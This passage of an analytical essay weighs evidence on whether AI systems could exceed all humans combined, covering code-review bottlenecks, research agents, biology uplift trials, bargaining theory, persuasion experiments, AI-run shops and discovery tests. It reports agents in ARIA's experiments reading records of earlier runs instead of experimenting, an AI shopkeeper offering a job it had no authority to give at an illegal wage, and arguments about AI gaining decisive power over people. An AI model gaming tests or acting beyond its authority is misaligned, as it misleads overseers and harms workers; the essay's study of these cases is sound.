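Output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The amounts of code and human review both start at 1. If AI raises the amount of code to 2.8 and review stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it to only 1.26. If review doubled and code stayed at 2.8, output would reach 2.27 with the same AI.

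Demirer and colleagues estimated the model's elasticity from the same pattern that the model explains, so its fit to the data doesn't prove that human review is the cause. The extra code could also be worse or longer than necessary, and they had no direct measure of its quality. Their data leave out most software that companies write for internal use.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The researchers can't tell whether this is because many of the extra apps are poor, which would be partly a lack of ability, or because users need time to find the good ones.

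### Developers who have changed how they work

METR's trials with experienced open-source developers provide some evidence about adaptation. The developers list tasks they plan to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decides whether they may use AI for each. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

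The true speed-up is probably larger than the measured one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI.

Some developers had started to run several agents at once and choose work that suited the agents, so people had clearly adapted. But the tools had also improved, and the trials can't separate the two effects. They do show that it would have been a mistake to conclude from the slowdown in early 2025 that AI couldn't write useful code.

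### Research agents that did the engineering but failed at the research

The best evidence for a lack of ability comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

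The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans helped only with matters such as a bug in the harness, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed.

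A bottleneck doesn't explain this well, because both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human experts later found, but the agents mainly added caveats instead of changing their approach.

The sample is tiny, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. The graders had also spent months on questions that the agents had only days to answer, and no human team attempted them under the same limits. A different harness might have helped, but a second run on one question, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, failed in much the same way. The study is therefore good evidence that those models lacked research judgement in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about newer models such as GPT-6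 Astra, which Kirgis and colleagues did not test.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 of them could use language models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

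Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so this result doesn't show that the models were useless. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and generally got further through the steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

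All three explanations probably played a part. The models lacked ability on one task, where they often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials. Some of the work depends on manual skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Many participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells, so more use alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

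*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) provides stronger evidence that people use models poorly. In this study of biology problems solved on a computer, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But the models often did better alone than with the novices, so people were failing to use abilities the models had.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two results, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That seems likely, although the studies used different people and tasks. The trial by Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so it doesn't measure how much current models would help.

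### Why only a lack of ability counts against a claim about capability

Suppose reviewers at a software company can read 100 code changes a week. If one system writes 1,000 good changes a week and another writes 10,000, the company would finish 100 a week with either system. Its output therefore provides no evidence about which system is more capable, or whether either exceeds a human team.

The same applies when people use a system badly. If a novice asks a model the wrong question, the result mostly reflects the novice's skill. So when someone claims a system exceeds all humans combined, a disappointing result counts against the claim only to the extent that the system itself couldn't do the work. Kirgis and colleagues' study is therefore more relevant to such a claim than the small rise in software releases, even though it covers only two papers. But all three explanations matter for a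 forecast of economic growth.

A human bottleneck can also result partly from the system's own limits. Companies have people review AI-written code partly because much of it still needs correcting. If a system could review code as reliably as an experienced maintainer, it could clear the review queue itself. Someone who blames human review for a poor result should therefore test whether the system could do the reviewing. For example, they could let it review code on a project where mistakes do little harm and compare its decisions with those of maintainers.

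Some steps can't be handed over in this way because they require another person's consent. Getting a building permit, for example, may take persuasion and bargaining, which are also abilities. But human engineers have to wait for permits too, so a fair comparison would make the AI system and the engineers wait on the same permit office.

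## Acting among people and organisations with different aims

Unlike a mathematics problem, the task of getting a wind farm built on land that belongs to five farmers can change depending on who attempts it. Once the farmers hear about the plan, they may ask for more money. Each knows the lowest rent she would accept and has a reason to hide it, and any of them can refuse, however good the engineering is. The developer, the farmers and the nearby village also disagree about what a good result would be, so nobody could write an answer key for this task.

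A system that outperforms people on virtually all tasks must also be better at acting among people and organisations with different aims, which is a large part of running a company or passing a law. Three older results from economics and voting theory help distinguish what a more capable system could do better from what no system could do.

### Knowledge scattered across many people

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody has all the knowledge needed to run an economy. Much of it concerns particular places and moments, such as which machine is idle this afternoon or which ship is leaving half empty. Hayek thought such knowledge can't be put into statistics, so a central planner never receives it. Prices help coordinate the economy without a planner. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without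 knowing why it is scarce.

Hayek was writing about human planners, and some of his argument might not apply to a far more capable system. Such a system could talk to every foreman in a country at the same time, or run an instance in every workshop. Knowledge would still be scattered across the workshops, but the instance in each one could use what was known there.

Some knowledge would remain out of the system's reach. A machinist may hear that a bearing is about to fail without being able to explain how she knows. The system might learn to do the same from recordings, but only if someone lets it install a microphone. A factory manager who expects a higher quota if he admits to spare capacity will probably keep quiet. Some knowledge also doesn't exist yet. For example, a farmer may not know what rent she would accept until she gets a real offer.

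### A vote that no option can win

Suppose a town has money for a swimming pool (A), a library (B) or a park (C), and its voters form three groups of equal size.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer the pool to the library. Groups 1 and 2 prefer the library to the park, and groups 2 and 3 prefer the park to the pool. So whichever the town builds, two thirds of the voters would have preferred a particular alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

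The majority has no favourite option, so no amount of intelligence will find one. But whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner. If the town first votes between the library and the park, the library wins and then loses to the pool. If it starts with the park and the pool, the park wins and then loses to the library. A town clerk who controls the agenda could therefore decide the outcome when a much cleverer system without that control could not.

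A capable system might still suggest a fourth option, such as a library with a small pool, that most voters prefer to all three, or persuade one group to change its ranking. Neither is always possible. Suppose the three groups have to divide £300 by majority vote. Whenever a group gets any money, the other two can vote to take its share and split it between them, so every division loses to some other division.

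### Bargains that fail even though both sides would gain

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a similar limit for bargaining. Suppose a seller values her piano at between £0 and £1,000, and a buyer values it at an amount in the same range, with every amount equally likely. Each knows only their own value. If the buyer values the piano more than the seller does, a sale creates a gain equal to the difference.

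If d is the gap as a fraction of £1,000, positive gaps occur with probability density 1 − d. If every worthwhile sale went through, the average gain would be

∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6, or about £167.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can achieve this when both sides act in their own interest, either can walk away, and nobody else puts in money. The buyer gains by pretending to want the piano less than he does, and the seller gains by pretending to want it more. Sometimes they overdo it and miss a sale that would have suited both. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only when the gap is at least £250, so the average gain is

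∫ from ¼ to 1 of d(1 − d) dd = 9/64, or about £141.

That is 84% of the possible gain, and a simple procedure can reach it. Both sides write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only their own strategy, the buyer offers two thirds of what the piano is worth to him plus £83, and the seller asks for two thirds of what it is worth to her plus £250. If the piano is worth £600 to the buyer and £500 to the seller, he offers £483 and she asks for £583, so they don't trade and miss a gain of £100.

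A brilliant mediator who knows only what the buyer and seller choose to reveal can't do better than £141 on average. But a capable system might know more. If it could tell from past purchases that the piano is worth at least £700 to the buyer and at most £300 to the seller, it could suggest £500 and both would accept.

A rich mediator could also solve the problem with money. It could charge the buyer only the value the seller states and pay the seller the value the buyer states, which leaves neither of them any reason to lie. The mediator would have to cover the difference, which would average £167, exactly as much value as the sales create on average.

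Inferring hidden values would get harder once people knew it was happening. A buyer who knows that a system is studying his purchases can shop elsewhere, and the seller may use an equally capable system herself. The loss matters most in one-off deals between two parties and shrinks quickly in markets with many buyers and sellers.

These results limit people too, so they don't rule out a system that is better than people at such work. If human negotiators get £110 out of the piano sales on average and a system gets £140, the system is better, even though both fall short of £167.

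### Persuasion against debaters and fundraisers

The best measurements of AI's social abilities concern persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI model that argued for the policy, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

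| Human persuaders | Shift towards the policy, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

All 56 human debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. No individual debater had an estimated effect higher than the AI average.

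Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI and showed them what it would have written in their place. This didn't significantly improve their results. Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. But when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

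The speed let it make about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limit. The number of claims predicted persuasion well across people and models, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children asked participants to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

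The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Any effect on a new donation decision was also too small to detect.

This is strong evidence that AI persuades strangers by text better than any single expert the researchers tested. It is weaker evidence that AI would outperform a group. Six debaters typing at once could write about as many words per reply as the AI, although more slowly, and a team could prepare paragraphs in advance. The experiments prevented this by disabling copy and paste and stopping people from typing while they waited for an answer. Both rules made the comparison more controlled, but they may have made the humans less persuasive.

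Persuading one listener is also simpler than getting five farmers to sign. The listener in these experiments had at most £1 at stake, didn't bargain and had no rival persuader offering something else.

### What happens when AI systems bargain

Language models have been negotiating since at least 2022, when Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. Cicero finished in the top 10% of players who had entered more than one game in an anonymous online league.

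Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried something closer to ordinary trade in December 2025. Its report, *Project Deal* (2026), describes how Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated for them without checking back. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One employee received a snowboard identical to one they already owned.

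The company also ran three copies of the market in which nobody had to hand anything over. In two of these copies, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

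The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. So a more capable negotiator can do better without the other side objecting, at least among colleagues trading things they want to get rid of. Anthropic did not include any human negotiators, so the experiment compares only models.

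*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had language models bargain over supply contracts with private information, and compared their results with what perfectly rational negotiators would have achieved. When the buyer made the first offer, the models reached a deal 98.4% of the time and captured 94.8% of the possible gains. But they needed about three rounds where rational negotiators would have needed one, and after subtracting losses from delay they kept only 66.7%. Rational negotiators would have captured all the possible gains in this game, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit doesn't explain the loss.

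Knowing what the other side wants doesn't necessarily help a model either. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave negotiating agents information about their partners' preferences. The agents modelled those preferences accurately from early on but often made concessions without asking for anything they valued in return. The final deals depended heavily on the opening offers. If this is also true of stronger models, a system could work out the other side's hidden values and still negotiate poorly.

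Total gains can hide such weaknesses. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents, which update their beliefs by the rules of probability, in the same trading game. Similar totals came from very different behaviour. The Bayesian agents often rejected offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and the language models accepted most of what they were offered. Other players who notice that an agent accepts most offers can take advantage of it by offering less.

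### AI managers with real shops

Running a business involves bargaining with staff, suppliers, customers and officials over many months. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office, and later others in New York and London. The first version lost money. With newer models, better tools and a rule requiring it to check costs before quoting a price, the shop avoided a loss in most weeks.

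The AI shopkeeper was still easy to exploit. Employees persuaded it that a colleague named Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business. It had no authority to hire anyone, but it offered another employee a security job at $10 an hour, which was below the legal minimum wage. A second AI agent, which Anthropic had appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, refused more than a hundred of the shopkeeper's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the models' training to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice.

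Andon Labs, a startup that had worked on the office shop, then opened a real shop in San Francisco. It gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and a shop on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock and hired two people, but it scheduled no one for opening day and had to find someone at the last minute, as SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports.

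After four months the business was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Employees arrived late 27 times, and each time Luna told them not to worry. Luna eventually dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that somebody first had to remind it of the lateness policy it had written.

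Andon Labs also put a Gemini-based agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within about a month it had taken $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000. It dealt well with some organisations, securing a permit for outdoor seating and opening accounts with wholesalers. But it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee blamed these purchases on the agent losing track of earlier orders, because the model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once.

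So some of these failures had little to do with other people's aims. A simulation also supports this. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents each manage 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, and four of the five did worse than a simple set of rules for restocking. Forgetting a delivery is a memory problem that better memory tools may fix. Luna's leniency and the shopkeeper's gullibility are closer to a lack of social ability.

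These trials are weak evidence of how far AI is behind human managers, because nobody ran the same shops with people in charge. New shops often lose money at first, and four months' rent in San Francisco comes to $30,000. Luna also started out on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and developers have released much stronger models since. But these results would have refuted a claim that a system exceeded all humans combined, because the AI failed at things many people can do, such as remembering their own lateness policy.

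### Two million agents on one platform

Many agents together might do better where one agent struggles. Li and colleagues tested this on MoltBook, a social network for more than two million AI agents. They added their own agents, which posed as ordinary members and posted three kinds of task.

The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Only 35 received any comment, and four (0.19% of all the questions) received a correct one. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7% of the questions correctly. On the 35 that received comments, it got seven right, compared with four in the comments.

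The second kind was school arithmetic with the necessary facts spread over several comments, so that an agent had to read them all. Of 103 such problems, 93 got no reply, but 11 of the 12 answers that agents attempted were correct. In the third kind, agents only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Of 50 threads, 35 got no reply. The other 15 got 17 replies, of which only six continued the sequence correctly.

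The society therefore did far worse than its members could have done alone, mostly because they didn't take part. But the agents had no reason to answer, and most people scrolling through a social network would ignore an exam question too. Li and colleagues didn't post the same tasks to a human network for comparison. A group of agents with assigned roles and a shared goal might also have done much better.

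Still, the experiment shows that a million instances don't become an organisation just by being able to read one another's posts. Anyone who adds up instances to claim that a cluster exceeds humanity would need to show that the cluster works together. Genewein and colleagues suggest it might do so through extreme internal cooperation among near-identical copies or through something like a market among specialists. A market of specialists would face its own versions of the piano problem if they pursued different goals.

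### Capability and power

The results a system gets when working with people depend on its power as well as its ability. It may need access to a building or a database, money to pay suppliers, legal authority to sign a contract, and enough trust that people will act on what it says.

At the San Francisco shop, humans signed the lease and helped with permits, and Andon Labs, not the AI, formally employs the staff (Fortune, 2026). If a landlord had refused to deal with Luna, that failure would have provided little evidence about its ability to run a shop. Luna once offered to send an employee an advance on her pay through Venmo, a payment app, but it had no account. It lacked access, but a more capable manager would have known that before offering.

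Power doesn't require much ability either. Stock exchanges use programs that halt trading when prices fall by a set percentage. Such a program only has to compare two numbers, yet it can stop thousands of investors from selling.

As with building permits, a fair comparison therefore gives the system and the people the same powers. For example, both could have the same budget, the same lease and a human representative who signs whatever they decide. Suppliers and officials would deal only with the representative, so they couldn't treat the two differently.

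In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. People today have roughly the same brains as people 10,000 years ago, yet they can do vastly more because they have better knowledge, tools and institutions. If human power comes from these, people can keep increasing it with new tools, including AI. They can also limit what AI systems are allowed to do without limiting how intelligent those systems are.

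Narayanan and Kapoor make a testable prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are some evidence against this, because the AI clearly beat trained individuals, but they don't refute it. Giving 20 pence to charity is hardly acting against one's interests, and the debaters worked alone, without even the ability to paste in a prepared paragraph.

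The bigger weakness of the argument is that a system can gain power by performing well. If a system raises three times as much money as professional fundraisers, people will soon give it more fundraising to do. Sometimes people give a system power before it has proved its ability, as Andon Labs did when it gave its agent $100,000 to find out whether it could manage a shop. People can withhold money and authority from AI systems, but a company may find this expensive once its rivals have stopped withholding them.

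### Whether one or two strengths could be decisive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think intelligence converts into power much more easily. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the book's companion website, claims that strong superiority "on one or two dimensions" may be enough for a decisive advantage. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, who had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered and fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning.

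Spanish technology was not decisive on its own in the conquest of the Aztec capital in 1521. Hernán Cortés had fewer than about a thousand Spaniards but tens of thousands of local allies, most of them enemies of the Aztecs, and smallpox had killed much of the city's population. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with several hundred men and similar weapons, and only four of them are known to have survived. But Cortés did assemble a coalition against a stronger power and hold it together, and a system that was very good at negotiating might be able to do the same.

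The page also argues that AI could think at least 10,000 times faster than people, even if a computer needed a thousand steps for each signal between brain cells. At that speed, waiting ten minutes for a human reply would be like waiting 69 days. The system could prepare thoroughly for each conversation, but it couldn't make the farmers decide any sooner. The persuasion experiments support the idea that speed alone can create an advantage, since slowing the AI down removed its lead. But that lead was only a few points on a 100-point scale, and most of it faded within months.

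A system's power over people depends on which skills it excels at. A large lead in breaking into computers might give it power over banks, hospitals and armies at once, but a large lead in chess gives it none. The system also has to use its lead before others copy the skill or disconnect the system. The best argument for Yudkowsky and Soares's position is that an attacker needs only one working route past defenders who have to guard them all, so a system could be dangerous even if it were poor at running shops.

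If Anyone Builds It says only that one or two strengths "may suffice", which is hard to dispute. But having a decisive advantage is different from being more capable than all humans combined. A system could win a conflict with one great strength and still be worse than people at hundreds of other tasks. A system that exceeded humanity at everything might never win a conflict, because it had no access to anything or no wish to fight.

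### Whether to credit humanity with perfect cooperation

Genewein and colleagues use a well-coordinated comparison group, although real humanity is divided. For most tasks, this makes the comparison a fairer test of ability. If the task is to design a better battery, it seems wrong to give humans a lower score because two laboratories are in a legal dispute.

If we assume that all humans cooperate perfectly, comparing them with a system is meaningless for tasks that involve dealing with disagreement. Suppose the task is to get 190 countries to agree on fishing limits. Perfectly cooperating humans would agree at once, leaving nothing to negotiate. No system could beat that result, and it would not measure people's skill at diplomacy.

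Perfect cooperation also requires a shared goal. A group trying to prove a theorem has one, so it makes sense to ask how well it could do if everybody worked together. But even if the voters who want a pool, a library or a park were honest, patient and well informed, whichever option they chose, a majority might still prefer another. We can't say what they would achieve "combined" until somebody decides what counts as success, for instance by measuring how much each group cares.

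The obvious fix is to separate the people doing the task from the people they have to negotiate with. A team of the world's best diplomats could cooperate perfectly with one another while the 190 governments stayed as stubborn as they are now. An AI system could then negotiate with the same governments, or a similar set in a later round, given the same authority to make offers as the diplomats had.

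This works as a test, but it does not compare the system with all humans, because the team can't include the ministers and voters whom the diplomats have to win over. For negotiation, persuasion and government, the most demanding sensible comparison is therefore with the best team that could be drawn from people outside the dispute.

Tegmark's "massive cluster of AIs" might belong to several companies with different aims, and its members might conceal things from one another or refuse to help. Testers who assume that the human team cooperates perfectly should assume the same of the cluster. A better test would have both teams organise themselves and measure what each gets done.

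## Tests that ask for scientific discoveries

A new discovery is not yet in any answer key, so asking a system for discoveries could reveal abilities that a test with known answers misses. Testers could give it an old scientific problem and hide the solution, along with everything people learned afterwards, or give it a problem that nobody has solved.

### The Einstein test

In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) propose giving an AI system only the knowledge available before a great discovery and asking it to make that discovery. They are interested in ideas that were new to humanity and changed human affairs. They exclude lucky finds, such as penicillin, and the results of exhaustive search. They begin with physics and mathematics because experts in those fields can check whether two differently worded theories are equivalent.

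The test has six steps:

1. The developers submit their system's design and training procedure, and a committee of experts checks them for bias towards a particular answer.
2. The committee reveals which discovery it has chosen. The developers may not adjust the system to suit it.
3. The committee collects what people knew before the discovery and removes anything later. For special relativity, the cut-off is 1905.
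4. The system trains on this material under supervision and can return to it during the test.
5. The committee poses a question that the original discoverers were asking. Historians of science help to word it so that it contains no hint of the answer, or even that an answer exists.
6. A separate team responds to requests for experiments. It supplies the results if people at the time could have done the experiment. Otherwise the system has to invent the apparatus first. The team can refuse experiments that cost far more than the original discovery needed.

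The system runs until it produces an answer or stops without one. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it. If the test revealed that the problem was solvable, the system would have an advantage over Einstein, who didn't know that when he started.

Benrimoh and colleagues would consider one success remarkable and five or ten extraordinary. They don't think a failure would rule out superintelligence, because the same system might do much better with the far larger amount of data available today. In *The Einstein Test*, a two-page version for the magazine Communications of the ACM, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) replaced "superintelligence" in the title with "transformative science", a more modest claim that fits the test better.

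Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can produce general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915. Musk objected that Einstein was an extreme exception among humans, so the test is really one for superintelligence, according to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Musk has a point, since AGI only has to match one person on most tasks and hardly anyone alive in 1911 could have found general relativity. But a system that could find it and do nothing else wouldn't be superintelligent.

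### How the question or the date can give away the answer

Benrimoh and colleagues suggest asking a system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, without using relativity. But nobody had measured time dilation when Einstein deduced it in 1905, so the question would give away one of his strangest results. It would be fairer to ask why Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, because physicists were already asking that at the time.

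If the cut-off date is too late, the training data can also contain part of the discovery. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes how Einstein realised in 1907 that a person falling off a roof feels no gravity. This led him to the equivalence principle, which holds that inside a small closed box nobody can tell gravity from steady acceleration. Einstein published an early form of the principle that same year, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 could read it. The model would still have to find the mathematics of curved spacetime and the right equations, which took Einstein years. Moving Hassabis's cut-off from 1911 to 1906 would make the test include what may have been Einstein's most original step.

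Judging equivalence is also difficult. By 1904 the physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published nearly all the equations of special relativity. They contain an altered time for moving objects, which Henri Poincaré regarded as fictitious but Einstein said was simply time. A system that tidied up Lorentz's equations would make the same predictions as Einstein and might pass a test of formal equivalence, but it would have missed his main idea. Judges would need to compare the explanations as well as the predictions.

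### Models trained only on old text

Today's leading models were all trained on text about relativity, so the test requires a new model that wasn't. Michael Hla built one with 3.29 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. According to its description page, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the model was trained on general text and then on physics texts, all from before 1900. The remaining stages are instruction training and "discovery RL", which is reinforcement learning (training by reward) aimed at making discoveries.

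Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is hard. According to the same page, Hla's standard base model "includes some post-1900 data". Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and reprints can contain modern footnotes. Testers can check for leaks by asking the model about later events such as the First World War. But a model that knows nothing about the war might still have been trained on one footnote about the speed of light, which could be enough to spoil the test.

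Training by reward could also leak the answer. If the reward depends on how close the model comes to the real discovery, it steers the model towards an answer that Einstein found without any such signal.

There is also too little old text to train a strong model. Hla's *GPT-1905* learned from about 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from books and newspapers. *Introducing talkie* presents a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, that learned from 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, nearly 60 times as many as talkie. A failure by one of these historical models would be weak evidence about AI in general, since a model of that size trained on modern text would be poor at research too.

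But Einstein had read much less. Someone who read 300 words a minute for 12 hours a day would get through fewer than 5 billion words in 60 years, while 40 billion tokens is roughly 30 billion words. Benrimoh and colleagues use a similar comparison to argue that how a mind learns matters more than how much it reads. If they're right, a better-designed system could pass the test using old text alone. Einstein also had eyes and hands and could talk to other physicists, which is partly why Benrimoh and colleagues would allow systems with real or simulated senses.

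Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 testing a model on a discovery too recent to be in its training data. This avoids the shortage of text, because the model can be trained on everything published until shortly before the discovery. In 2025 an AI system given only introductory information proposed a microbiology hypothesis that matched a research team's unpublished findings. Discoveries on the scale of relativity are rare, though, so such tests would mostly use smaller ones. Scientists also tend to discuss their ideas in talks and earlier papers, which may be in the training data.

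In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues disguise landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms and ask a model to reconstruct the solutions. This makes it harder for the model to recall the discovery, but doesn't prevent it. Anyone who has read about relativity would recognise a puzzle about two travellers whose clocks disagree, even if it never mentioned light or Einstein. The puzzle's writer also knows the answer and has already removed the irrelevant facts, which the original discoverers had to do themselves.

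### Invented worlds with hidden laws

An AI can't have read the laws of a newly invented universe, so it has to work them out. ARIA, a British research funding agency, used this idea in its "Albert" experiments. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each has about five rules, which differ from those on Earth, and ARIA keeps them secret so that they don't end up in training data.

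Albert is a team of AI agents that has three to six simulated instruments in each world. One agent explores, a second proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third picks which hypothesis to test, and a fourth runs the experiment. A fifth condenses the records when they get too long. The team has up to 24 hours to submit its theory.

With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the world of cause and effect. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found only two of the chemistry rules but all the cause-and-effect rules. With either model, it found at most three of the five rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, and some of those rules were not found by any model ARIA tried. But scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

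ARIA scored models generously, counting only the best of three runs in each world and not penalising wrong rules, so a theory with twenty bad guesses and five good ones would get full marks. ARIA reports no results for people, so we can't tell whether a good scientist would have done better. But models can't get the rules from memory, so the results are good evidence that they can work out some unfamiliar laws by experiment.

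They are also good evidence that agents will take shortcuts. In early runs, some agents tried to read the records of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments, so ARIA had to isolate the runs from one another. A historical Einstein test would need similar precautions.

Researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi used real data instead. Fairly simple AI methods found patterns among dozens of particles in experimental results from the 1950s and 1960s, according to WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026). Physicists took decades to find the same patterns, but during that time they were also collecting the data and working out which properties to record. The Abu Dhabi researchers could start with a dataset that they knew contained a pattern.

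### Whether language models can form new hypotheses

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks today's language models would fail the test with general relativity for a deeper reason than a shortage of text. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: induction, which finds a general rule in many observations; deduction, which works out what follows from a rule; and abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising.

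He argues that induction couldn't have produced general relativity, because the observations gave almost no reason to change Newton's theory. The only known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, which shifted by an extra 43 arcseconds (about an eightieth of a degree) per century. Astronomers blamed it on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had very little error to reduce. Deduction couldn't have produced the theory either, because it needs axioms to start from, and the right ones were missing.

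Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed abduction and managed it by imagining how it feels to fall or to stand in an accelerating lift. Language models only manipulate words and symbols, so Zahavy considers them "structurally incapable" of abduction. He thinks AI systems might manage it with "world models", simulated environments in which they can act and see what happens.

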